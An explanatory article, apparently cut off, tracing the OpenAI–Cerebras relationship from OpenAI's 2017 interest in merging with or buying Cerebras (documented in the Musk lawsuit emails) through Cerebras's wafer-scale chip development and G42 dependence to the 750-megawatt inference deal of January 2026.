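# How the OpenAI–Cerebras partnership came about, 2017 to 2026

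## What did OpenAI and Cerebras agree in January 2026, and who are they?

On January 14, 2026, OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, announced a multi-year agreement to use computing systems made by Cerebras Systems, a chip company in Sunnyvale, California. The agreement covers 750 megawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electrical power the machines draw. OpenAI (2026) said the capacity would come online in stages through 2028. Cerebras (2026) said the same day that the first systems would go into service in 2026 and that the full system would be the world's largest high-speed deployment of its kind.

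Neither company initially gave a price. People familiar with the deal put it at more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026), and anonymous sources gave the Wall Street Journal the same figure. Cerebras (2026) later valued the deal at more than $20 billion in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that May. Cerebras hosts the machines, so OpenAI pays to use them and does not have to install them in its own data centers.

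### The two companies

Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015, as a non-profit research company. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprints their press release, which stated the goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need to earn a financial return. Ten years later, OpenAI had a large commercial business. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time of the deal and that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion. OpenAI did not have enough computing capacity to keep up with that growth. It had signed cloud contracts worth about $600 billion with Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others, was developing its own processor with the chip designer Broadcom, and had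 agreed to use forthcoming chips from AMD, the main rival to market leader Nvidia.

Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, incorporated the company in April 2016 with Gary Lauterbach, Sean Lie, Michael James and Jean-Philippe Fricker. Some accounts, including the Reuters story in BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026), give 2015 as the founding year, which is when the founders say they had the idea. In the prospectus, they say they bet that AI would need purpose-built processors, as computer graphics had before it, and that adapting an existing design would not be enough, so they would have to start from scratch.

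Cerebras built a single processor the size of a dinner plate. Chipmakers normally print many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut it into separate chips. Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece. Its current processor, the third-generation Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE-3), measures 46,225 square millimeters, while the largest known chip before Cerebras measured about 840, according to the company. The processor is this large so that data can stay on one piece of silicon, where it moves much faster than it does between chips.

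Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, but for some years few customers wanted them. Revenue rose from $24.6 million in 2022 to $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025. Much of it came from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which accounted for 87 percent of sales in the first half of 2024. Cerebras sells whole machines to customers who want them on their own premises and rents out computing time on machines it runs itself.

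Even at $10 billion, the lower figure reported in the press, the deal was worth about twenty times Cerebras's 2025 sales but less than 2 percent of what OpenAI had already promised to cloud providers. SiliconANGLE noted that some analysts doubted whether OpenAI could pay for all the capacity it had ordered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and an early personal investor in Cerebras, answered that the payments were spread over time and that future revenue would cover them.

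### Training, inference and speed

Developers train an AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question, write a program or hold a conversation. Cerebras machines can do both, but OpenAI's announcement concerns only inference.

Most of the work in both stages runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers designed these chips to draw images on a screen, which requires many small calculations at the same time. Training and running a language model largely require the same kind of calculation. Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, became the industry's dominant supplier.

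A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It normally writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it, so a long answer takes longer than a short one even if other machines are idle. The speed for a single user, measured in tokens per second, is different from total capacity. A data center can serve millions of people while responding slowly to each of them. OpenAI described what it was buying as "ultra low-latency" computing. Latency is the delay between a request and its response.

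The delay hardly matters for a short answer in a chat window, since the text appears about as fast as most people read. It began to matter more when developers released reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before answering, and agents, which carry out a task by calling a model repeatedly. A coding agent reads some files, proposes a change, runs the program, looks at the errors and tries again, and each step has to wait for the one before it.

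An agent that needs 20 such steps and writes 1,000 tokens in each spends 200 seconds writing at 100 tokens per second, and about 13 seconds at 1,500 tokens per second. A programmer can wait 13 seconds, but 200 seconds is long enough to turn to something else and lose track of the work. Cerebras argues in its prospectus that developers tend to abandon tools that interrupt them like this. The whole task speeds up by less than the writing does, because running the program and its tests takes as long as before.

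A voice assistant has a stricter limit and must begin its reply within a fraction of a second, because people notice even a one-second pause in conversation. A faster model also has time to look something up or reason for longer before the silence becomes awkward.

The speeds in the coding example differ by a factor of 15 because Cerebras advertises responses "up to 15×" faster than on GPU-based systems. In a note to its January statement, Cerebras said the comparisons rest on outside benchmarks or its own internal tests, and that results vary with workload, configuration, date and model. In its prospectus, it ties the figure to benchmarks on leading open-source models. OpenAI's flagship models are closed, so these benchmarks are at best indirect evidence of how much faster those models would run on Cerebras systems.

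### Why the contract counts megawatts

Large AI contracts often specify computing capacity by electrical power rather than by number of computers. For example, Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to a six-year deal for 457 megawatts of capacity built on AMD chips.

One reason is that electricity supply and cooling limit how many machines a data center can hold, and Cerebras calls power the largest operating expense in AI computing. Another is that new chips come out while a contract is still being filled. OpenAI's capacity arrives over about three years, and the roadmap that NVIDIA (2026) published in December 2026 for its own collaboration with Cerebras lists two successors to the current CS-3, the CS-4 and CS-5, for 2027. An order for a fixed number of CS-3 machines might be out of date before the last of them arrived.

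Megawatts measure the power an installation uses, not its output. Two 750-megawatt installations can produce very different numbers of tokens, depending on the chips, the software and how fast each user wants the answer. Chip companies therefore compete on output per megawatt, and Nvidia used that measure to advertise the joint system. Comparing OpenAI's 457 megawatts of AMD capacity with its 750 megawatts from Cerebras shows their relative electrical loads, but not how much work each will do.

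### The reasons each company gave

Sachin Katti, an infrastructure executive at OpenAI, said the company's strategy was to build a hardware portfolio that "matches the right systems to the right workloads", with Cerebras reserved for fast responses. On this account, the wafer-sized chips handle jobs in which a user or an agent is waiting, and do not replace GPUs. Katti also said that OpenAI was particularly interested in running coding applications on Cerebras (insideHPC, *Cerebras Scores $10B Deal with OpenAI*, 2026).

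OpenAI also made a commercial argument, writing that when AI responds in real time, users "do more with it, stay longer ...". Cerebras's founders used almost the same words in their letter to investors four months later, so the two passages are hardly independent evidence. The founders pointed to Google's experience that small delays in search results reduce the number of searches people make. That is a reasonable precedent, but neither company's January statement includes any measurement of how speed changes what people do with a language model.

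OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention cost or Nvidia. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was short of capacity of every kind and was looking for cheaper and more efficient alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs. Katti's wish for a "resilient" portfolio fits with that, since a company with several suppliers is less exposed to any one supplier's prices and delays, but he did not make that connection himself. The reason OpenAI gave in public was speed.

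Cerebras called the partnership "a decade in the making" and said the two companies' teams had met frequently since 2017, sharing research and a belief that the growth of models would one day require a new kind of hardware. Feldman compared fast inference to broadband, which allowed uses of the internet that nobody had attempted over dial-up. In an interview at the time, he said "this extraordinary demand for fast compute" was driving the market.

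In 2017, OpenAI considered merging with Cerebras or buying it. The decade is the age of the two companies, not the length of a negotiation. Feldman gave CNBC a much shorter history of the deal, according to SiliconANGLE. Engineers from both companies had been working to make OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, run well on Cerebras's processor. Technical conversations during that work led to a term sheet, a preliminary outline of a contract, shortly before Thanksgiving 2025.

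### Timeline

- **2017:** The two companies' teams begin to meet, and OpenAI considers merging with Cerebras or buying it.
- **2020:** Cerebras delivers its first systems.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **September 2024:** Cerebras files to go public, a plan it later abandons.
- **August 2025:** Cerebras begins to offer OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120B.
- **November 2025:** OpenAI and Cerebras sign a term sheet.
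- **December 2025:** The companies sign the contract, called the Master Relationship Agreement.
- **January 14, 2026:** They announce the 750-megawatt deal.
- **March 2026:** Cerebras begins a partnership with Amazon Web Services.
- **May 2026:** Cerebras lists on the Nasdaq exchange at $185 a share.
- **June 23, 2026:** Cerebras reports first-quarter revenue of $193.4 million.
- **August 12, 2026:** Cerebras raises its forecast of core revenue for 2026 to between $880 million and $890 million.
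- **Early October 2026:** Altman calls Cerebras a close partner after OpenAI chooses Nvidia GPUs for the "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-6.1 Sol, as 杨 reported in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*.
- **November 12, 2026:** Cerebras reports a $26 billion order backlog and announces Microsoft as a customer, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*.
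- **December 1, 2026:** Cerebras and Nvidia announce a multiyear collaboration on inference.
- **December 4, 2026:** Cerebras shares fall almost 18 percent after a report that OpenAI is missing its revenue target, according to Prior (2026), in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*.

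## Why did OpenAI think of buying Cerebras in 2017?

OpenAI's founders thought that progress in AI depended on computing power and that Google had far more of it than they did. Cerebras was designing a processor that the founders believed would put OpenAI ahead. They discussed merging with Cerebras in July 2017 and, by September, buying it through Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, but neither deal took place.

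Most of the evidence comes from the founders' own messages. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in February 2018, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in 2024. He accused them of betraying the organization's non-profit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The lawsuit made many early emails public. That December, OpenAI (2024) published another selection with a commentary, arguing that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles both sets in date order. At least four of these messages mention Cerebras, usually in a line or two.

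### Why the founders wanted more hardware

In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2. Brockman told the court in 2026 that the first version ran on 16 processor cores. He said the team doubled the number of cores every week, and the program became twice as good each time. The team expected the improvement to fade, but "it never did", he said. Lawler and Lopatto (2026) reported his testimony in The Verge's live coverage of the trial.

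On June 12, 2017, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, told Musk in a progress report that each Dota experiment used more than a thousand cores, even for a simplified version with one player on each side. He wrote that a lab can use computing power to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and he credited the big, fast experiments with 95 percent of progress. Large clusters had not helped with those in the past, so a university lab could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs on a single job, and could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete seriously had grown by a factor of 10 to 100, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied the next day that they should find the least expensive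 way to stop computing power from being a constraint.

Sutskever made the argument at greater length on July 12, in an email to Musk and Brockman titled "The business of building AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. He wrote that breakthroughs had historically come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If a run takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Hardware speed therefore limits what anyone can discover.

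Suppose an experiment takes 70 days on a lab's cluster. Nine more identical clusters, each working separately, would let the lab run ten such experiments at once, but each would still take 70 days. A machine ten times as fast would finish one in a week. Cerebras was aiming for this kind of speedup with its wafer-sized processor. Sutskever didn't describe the design in his email, but he predicted that AI hardware would become ten times faster every year for four or five years, and he expected the gain to come from new, highly parallel designs rather than smaller transistors.

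The 2017 argument for buying Cerebras was entirely about training AI models. OpenAI had no chatbot then, and the argument did not include answering users faster, which was OpenAI's reason for the 2026 contract.

### Google's lead and the limits of a non-profit

OpenAI had 600 GPUs in July 2017. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI laboratories, had around 100,000, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He had worked at Google, so his estimate for Google may have been more accurate than an outsider's. Google also designed its own AI processor, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and OpenAI had no equivalent.

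Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. OpenAI's 2017 tax return shows revenue of about $33 million, mostly from donations, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Buying the GPUs and running them for a year would have used roughly half of that. Sutskever also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year. He thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total and presented that figure as encouraging, but $10 billion was about 300 times OpenAI's 2017 revenue.

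A non-profit could get some computing power through gifts and discounts. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of cloud computing over three years for $10 million if OpenAI evaluated and promoted Microsoft's software. Musk replied that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. Deals like this were worth tens of millions of dollars, but raising billions would probably require investors, and a charity has no shares to sell them. Altman testified at the trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, Axios reported.

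### July 2017: exclusive access and merger terms

Sutskever ended his July 12 email by saying that OpenAI had to produce the best AI results each year, buy the 5,000 GPUs, grow from 55 employees to 200 by January 2020, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

Sutskever saw two ways to get that advantage. The first was a card with four chips, which someone whose name is blacked out in the published email had told OpenAI he could build in two years. Sutskever thought the card would match a third-generation TPU, and that enough of them would bring OpenAI almost level with Google. The second was Cerebras, whose design he considered far better than either the card or the TPU. "If they're real", he wrote, exclusive access to Cerebras's chips "would put us far ahead of the competition". He had a "structural idea" for securing this access, subject to more due diligence (an investigation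 of the company before a deal), and wanted to discuss it by phone.

Buying Cerebras made more sense than ordering its chips because OpenAI could then keep the processor to itself. If the processor worked and Cerebras sold it to everyone, Google could buy it in far larger numbers, and the added speed would not have put OpenAI ahead.

The condition that the chips be real mattered because Cerebras was 15 months old and had no working chip. Its engineers still had to work out how to power and manufacture a processor of that size, and the company did not announce its first Wafer-Scale Engine until 2019, according to the blog post *The $1.1 Billion Validation—and the 87% Problem* (2025). In 2017 OpenAI could study the design and question the engineers, but it could not measure how fast the processor ran a model. There is also reason to be cautious about Sutskever's confidence, because two other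 forecasts in the same email proved wrong. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and OpenAI to have completely solved the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, by the end of August.

Brockman met Musk the next day, July 13. That evening he texted a summary to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. He wrote that Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about GPUs, and that they had talked "about the reverse merger idea a bit" for Cerebras. They then discussed OpenAI's legal structure, "independent of cerebras". Musk said a non-profit had been right at the start but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

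In a reverse merger, the company that is formally bought usually ends up in control of the combined business. Brockman didn't say which company would formally buy the other. Perhaps the plan was for OpenAI's team to move into Cerebras, which could already issue shares, and run the combined company from there. That would fit Sutskever's phrase "structural idea", but no message confirms it. In its 2024 commentary, OpenAI described the plan only as an idea to merge with a hardware startup.

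On July 20 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman another progress report. After news about a robot hand and the Dota program, he listed three upcoming tasks: designing a for-profit structure, negotiating "merger terms" with Cerebras and doing "more due diligence" on the company.

Sutskever's emailed list of things still to do is the strongest evidence that OpenAI seriously considered buying Cerebras. He put negotiating with Cerebras ahead of "more" investigation of the company, which implies that OpenAI had already examined it to some extent but had not finished. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication that reported on the emails, wrote that it was not clear how far the discussions had gone.

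A day later Brockman sent Musk a three-stage plan for OpenAI. It would remain a non-profit for AI research until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company for "AI research + hardware" in 2018, and become a government project at an unknown date. The unredacted part of the plan does not mention Cerebras, but it shows that the founders imagined the new company making or owning hardware from the beginning. A merger required a company with shares, and the need for hardware was a main reason to create one.

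### Tesla and the dispute over control

OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota on August 11. That night, Musk wrote that the win was the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever met Musk later that month at Musk's estate south of San Francisco to discuss OpenAI's future, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Negotiations over a for-profit company lasted about six weeks.

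On August 28, Zilis sent Musk notes on a long conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. They were confident about software and machine learning but not about hardware, and they hoped Musk would spend some of his time on it. They also wanted to start by raising much more than $100 million, because they feared the data center alone would cost that much. But they asked whether Musk really needed absolute control, and insisted on a guarantee that no one person would control AGI if they built it. Musk called this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

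The talks continued anyway. Zilis told Brockman on September 4 that Musk seemed unwilling to move from a stake of 50 to 60 percent. A draft shareholding table from that month gives Musk 51.20 percent, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each. In mid-September Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and the other three hold three seats between them, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as more directors joined. He also wanted to be chief executive. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, to carry out the plan.

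Five days later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter signed "Greg & Ilya". Its main objection was that Musk's terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Cerebras appeared further down, under smaller concerns. Sutskever wrote that if they decided to buy the company, "my strong sense is that it'll be done through Tesla", and he asked why they should do this when they could also buy it from within OpenAI. He argued that Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder returns did not match OpenAI's mission, so the result might not be best for OpenAI.

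He didn't explain what might go wrong in practice. If Tesla owned Cerebras, Tesla's management would decide how many processors OpenAI received, at what price, and whether anyone else could have them. Tesla was developing AI for self-driving cars and had its own uses for fast hardware. Musk had hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI that June to lead Tesla's computer vision work, and had written that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". In a disagreement over supply, Tesla's directors would have had to favor Tesla, which would then have had the exclusive access that Sutskever had wanted for OpenAI in July.

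Tesla could afford to buy Cerebras, which was an argument for making the purchase through Tesla instead. Musk wrote in November 2018 that Tesla had cash flow "on the order of billions of dollars per year" to build hardware, while OpenAI depended on donations, many of which came from Musk in 2017. To buy Cerebras itself, OpenAI would first have had to set up the new for-profit company and raise money through it. That company would also have had shareholders, but as a public benefit corporation it could have weighed its stated purpose against their returns.

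Some later accounts describe the letter differently. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI execs mused over Cerebras acquisition in 2017* reports that Sutskever suggested Tesla as the buyer, but in the letter he was objecting to an arrangement he expected others to choose. The article also gives dependence on Nvidia as the motive, but in the emails Sutskever was asking for thousands more GPUs and worried about competition from Google.

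Musk replied nine minutes after the letter. He wrote, "This is the final straw," and told them either to leave and do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a non-profit. He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying, and added, "Discussions are over." Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

The two sides still gave opposite accounts of this break at the 2026 trial. Brockman testified that Musk had supported a for-profit company but insisted on complete control of it, partly because this would help him raise the $80 billion he wanted for a colony on Mars (Reuters, *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial*, 2026). Musk told jurors that his majority would have shrunk quickly as new investors joined. In his view, the others had broken an agreement because they wanted as much of the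 company as possible for themselves (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*).

Documents from 2017 partly support each of them. Musk did ask in writing for initial control. But according to Fortune (2026), Brockman wrote in his private notes that September, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and thought Musk's terms would ruin "the economics" as well as the founders' freedom to choose. He and Sutskever also admitted in their letter that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. So concern for OpenAI's mission was not their only reason for refusing to put Musk, or Tesla, in charge.

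### What Brockman told the court about Cerebras

Glitchwire, an online publication, has the fullest account of Brockman's testimony on Cerebras. He reportedly described the planned chips as "the compute we thought we were going to need" and said Musk had been open to a deal. By this account, the founders believed that exclusive access to Cerebras's hardware, installed in large data centers, could get them to AGI.

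Much of this agrees with the emails. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that the chips would put OpenAI far ahead, and Brockman's text message of July 13 contains no sign that Musk resisted the merger idea. Brockman's summary of the meeting began "Went well!" But he was not a neutral witness when he recalled these events nine years later, since he was a defendant and, like Altman, had invested in Cerebras.

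Glitchwire also reports that Brockman wrote in a 2017 email, introduced as evidence, that exclusive access would give OpenAI "an overwhelming hardware advantage over Google". The article gives no exhibit number. The phrases "exclusive access" and "overwhelming hardware advantage" both appear in the email Sutskever sent to Musk and Brockman on July 12, so the article most likely attributes Sutskever's email to Brockman by mistake, though Brockman may have written a similar one. The Verge's descriptions of the exhibits released up to May 1, 2026, don't mention Cerebras, but Brockman was still testifying on May 5, and the lawyers could have introduced other documents by then.

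The verdict did not settle any of these details. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported in May that Musk had lost. His case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the jury did not have to decide why the merger with Cerebras had failed.

### Why nothing came of the idea

The simplest explanation is that the plan no longer had a buyer after September 20. The for-profit company would have been the obvious buyer, but the negotiations over it had ended. Tesla was the alternative, and Sutskever had just objected to it. The remaining non-profit could not afford an acquisition, and Musk was threatening to withdraw his money. He had already agreed in August to hold back his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. His adviser put his gifts for 2017 at $16 million by then, almost half of OpenAI's revenue for the year. On November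 6 Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, according to Fortune, although Brockman's notes show that he doubted the promise.

Glitchwire also gives this explanation, saying the merger talks collapsed because Musk wanted control and the others did not trust him to give it up. The dates fit, but the article cites no document or testimony for the connection. In his replies to the letter, Musk ended discussions about the company as a whole and did not mention Cerebras. The letter treated the purchase as undecided ("in the event we decide"), two months after Sutskever had planned to negotiate terms. The idea may already have been losing momentum for other reasons.

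The due diligence could be one reason the plan ended. If OpenAI's engineers concluded that Cerebras might never manage to manufacture its processor, that would have been enough to end it. The published emails do not include the engineers' findings, a price, draft terms or a reply from Cerebras, whose founders would have had to agree to sell a company they had started the year before.

Cerebras has confirmed that the two companies' teams were meeting in 2017. This is consistent with merger talks, but it doesn't show whether Cerebras received an offer or wanted one. Data Center Dynamics concluded only that the deal appeared not to have progressed.

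OpenAI's interest in special hardware outlasted the quarrel. On New Year's Day 2018 Sutskever thanked Musk for pushing OpenAI to build custom hardware. At the end of that month Brockman listed three things OpenAI had to build in the next three years, with custom AI hardware first, followed by a massive data center and the best software team. He gave an example of the hardware, but the name is blacked out in the published email. It could be Cerebras, or the designer of the four-chip card, or someone else.

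By then Musk was again pressing for a solution based on Tesla. Karpathy had advised him that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", and Musk forwarded the advice to Brockman and Sutskever, adding that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google. OpenAI wrote in its commentary that its team did not want to work at Tesla. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI lost its most likely source of money for buying a chip company.

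In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped investor returns, which allowed it to raise capital without Musk or Tesla. It did not use the new structure to buy Cerebras, so the dispute over control can explain why the plan stopped in the autumn of 2017, but not why OpenAI didn't revive it then. Altman was already pursuing another source of computing power by December 2018, when he told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

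## Why was there no deal between 2018 and mid-2025?

Cerebras had no working processor until the summer of 2019, and for several years afterwards it sold machines for training AI models, at first in very small numbers. OpenAI got most of its computing power from Microsoft, on Nvidia GPUs. From 2023 the Abu Dhabi company G42 bought most of what Cerebras sold. OpenAI eventually ordered an inference service, which Cerebras did not offer until August 2024.

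### Evidence of contact after 2017

When Cerebras announced the deal in January 2026, it said the two companies' teams had "met frequently since 2017". The emails from Musk's lawsuit support this for 2017, but the only sources for later years are Cerebras and one of its investors. Cerebras said the teams had shared research and early work, but it gave no dates and named no participants.

News reports repeated the claim without adding evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI's $10B Cerebras Deal Promises 15x Faster AI Speed* describes years of collaboration behind the scenes, but attributes this account to Cerebras. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that OpenAI reportedly considered using the chips as early as 2017, and that it was unclear why the company decided against them.

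The investor is Eclipse, a venture capital firm that wrote its first memo on Cerebras in March 2016. Eclipse writes in *How an unreasonable pitch became the backbone of the reasoning era* that Altman and Feldman "had long collaborated", but gives no example. It also writes that its founder, Lior Susan, brought up fast inference with Altman in early 2025, when Cerebras was looking for a well-known AI company to prove the value of its technology. An investor would hardly have needed to raise the subject if engineers at the two companies had been discussing a purchase for years. They may have met often to talk about research without discussing a sale.

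Cerebras's accounts show that OpenAI can't have been a large customer. All customers other than G42 together paid $13.3 million in 2023 and $17.7 million in the first half of 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*. Altman also owned shares in Cerebras, which gave him a reason to follow the company but isn't evidence that the two teams met regularly.

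### Eighteen months without a working chip

Cerebras's founders had worked together at SeaMicro, a server company that AMD bought for $334 million in 2012 and shut down three years later. They raised $27 million for Cerebras in May 2016. By November 2018 investors valued the company at $1 billion, The Next Platform reports, though it still had no working chip.

Manufacturing flaws were one of the main obstacles. If a factory left an average of one random flaw in every 10 square centimeters of silicon, a large conventional chip of 8.4 square centimeters would have a 43 percent chance of being flawless, and the manufacturer could throw away the bad ones. A processor the size of Cerebras's, 462 square centimeters, would have about 46 flaws on average and practically no chance of being flawless. Cerebras therefore added spare circuits so that its processor could shut down a faulty part and send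 data around it. Makers of memory chips already did this, but Cerebras believes that nobody had done it for processors.

The pieces of the wafer also had to communicate, though factories normally leave them unconnected. Cerebras developed a way to wire them together during production, but it had to persuade TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, to change its process. Pierre Lamond, a partner at Eclipse, arranged a meeting by calling TSMC's Morris Chang, whom he had known since the 1960s. According to Eclipse, a startup could not have got that meeting through TSMC's sales staff.

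Fortune (2019) reported that standard design software could not lay out a processor with 1.2 trillion transistors, so Cerebras wrote its own. The engineers then had to work out how to power the processor without melting the circuit board, mount it without cracking it, and cool it evenly.

Feldman later said that for 18 months between 2017 and 2019 "we couldn't make a single chip work", while Cerebras spent $8 million a month. He reported the lack of progress to his board every six weeks. At that rate the 18 months cost $144 million, about a fifth of the $715 million that Cerebras had raised by the end of 2021. The processor worked in the summer of 2019, and Cerebras unveiled it that August. Feldman gave this account around the time of the 2026 stock-market listing, when it made the company look persistent, but it is consistent with the dates of the first chip.

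If OpenAI had bought Cerebras in the autumn of 2017, it would have had to pay for most of this work. Cerebras spent $8 million in a month, about a quarter of OpenAI's revenue for all of 2017. OpenAI would also have waited almost two years for its first processor, while Sutskever had wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

### Fast machines that few people bought

The first Wafer-Scale Engine had 400,000 processor cores and 18 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Cerebras sold it inside a machine called the CS-1. IEEE Spectrum's *Cerebras’s Giant Chip Will Smash Deep Learning’s Speed Barrier* reports that each CS-1 consumed 20 kilowatts and that its cooling system filled about three-quarters of the case.

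Cerebras sold about 12 first-generation machines (CS-1s) and about 300 second-generation ones, according to *The Story Behind Cerebras' $63 Billion IPO*, Podcast Digest's summary of a May 2026 interview with Feldman. Twelve CS-1s draw about 240 kilowatts, and OpenAI ordered more than 3,000 times that capacity in December 2025.

Most of the early buyers were research institutions, including Lawrence Livermore, Argonne and Sandia national laboratories in the United States and EPCC, a supercomputing center in Edinburgh. The drug company GSK used Cerebras machines to speed up its research. Such customers run simulations as well as AI models and have staff who can program unusual computers, but they buy only a few machines at a time. In 2022 Cerebras lost $177.7 million on revenue of $24.6 million.

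In their letter to investors, the founders blame the timing. They write that "the market wasn't ready", few people were training AI models and GPUs were not yet limiting anyone. Feldman said in the interview that for two or three years "absolutely nobody cared" how fast the machines were.

This explanation fits 2020 and 2021 but not 2023. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, companies were competing for scarce GPUs to train their own models, so a faster training machine should have sold well. Yet Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2023 was only $8.7 million. The Next Platform noted that sales to customers other than G42 had been falling that year, but could not tell whether those customers were uninterested or Cerebras had too few machines to sell them.

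Software was probably part of the problem. Most AI developers wrote their programs for Nvidia's GPUs, using tools that Nvidia had been improving since 2007. Cerebras's compiler translates models written in PyTorch, a common framework, but customers still have to move their training work to a new kind of machine and trust that it will run properly. Cerebras warned in the *Risk Factors* of its September 2024 stock-market filing that potential customers might be "unwilling or unable to convert" from their existing systems. Other AI chip startups, including Graphcore, SambaNova and Groq, also failed to win much of the training market from Nvidia, so the difficulty was not specific to wafer-sized chips.

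### OpenAI's suppliers before 2025

OpenAI had found another way to get large amounts of computing power by the time Cerebras's first chip worked. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model it released that year, on Nvidia GPUs in a Microsoft cluster.

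In 2017 OpenAI's founders wanted Cerebras's processor because they could not match the size of Google's computing clusters. Microsoft's money later solved much of that problem by paying for ordinary GPUs, so OpenAI no longer had to bet on a new kind of chip. Cerebras also could not have supplied comparable computing power in 2020, since it sold about a dozen first-generation machines in total.

The arrangement with Microsoft also made it harder for OpenAI to change suppliers. OpenAI rented its computing power rather than running large data centers of its own, so a big order from Cerebras would have needed either Microsoft's cooperation or somewhere outside Microsoft's cloud to house the machines. Microsoft had little reason to help, since it was designing its own AI chip, Maia, which it announced in November 2023. Cerebras listed Microsoft as a competitor in the 2024 filing. Meanwhile, OpenAI's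 engineers were investing in GPU software, and in 2021 they released Triton, a language for writing fast GPU code.

ChatGPT made the shortage of computing power urgent again. Reuters reported in October 2023 that OpenAI was considering making its own AI chips and had examined a company it might buy, which Reuters could not identify. A year later, Reuters reported that OpenAI was designing a chip with Broadcom, planned to have TSMC manufacture it from 2026, and would also use AMD's chips through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI was therefore looking for alternatives to Nvidia at least two years before it signed with Cerebras.

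In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new project before going elsewhere. The change made it easier for OpenAI to contract directly with a company like Cerebras, and it came in the same months that Susan, by Eclipse's account, approached Altman.

### How G42 kept Cerebras in business

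G42 is a technology group founded in 2018 and backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, wanted to build large AI computing centers when nearly everyone else was buying from Nvidia. Eclipse says Susan knew the sheikh through another company and introduced Cerebras to him. Staff from Eclipse and Cerebras made more than 20 trips to Abu Dhabi before G42 agreed to a pilot project.

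G42 first bought about 1 percent of Cerebras in 2021, according to *Quick S-1 Teardown*, venture investor Matt Turck's summary of the 2024 filing. That November, the Abu Dhabi Growth Fund co-led a $250 million investment that valued Cerebras at about $4 billion.

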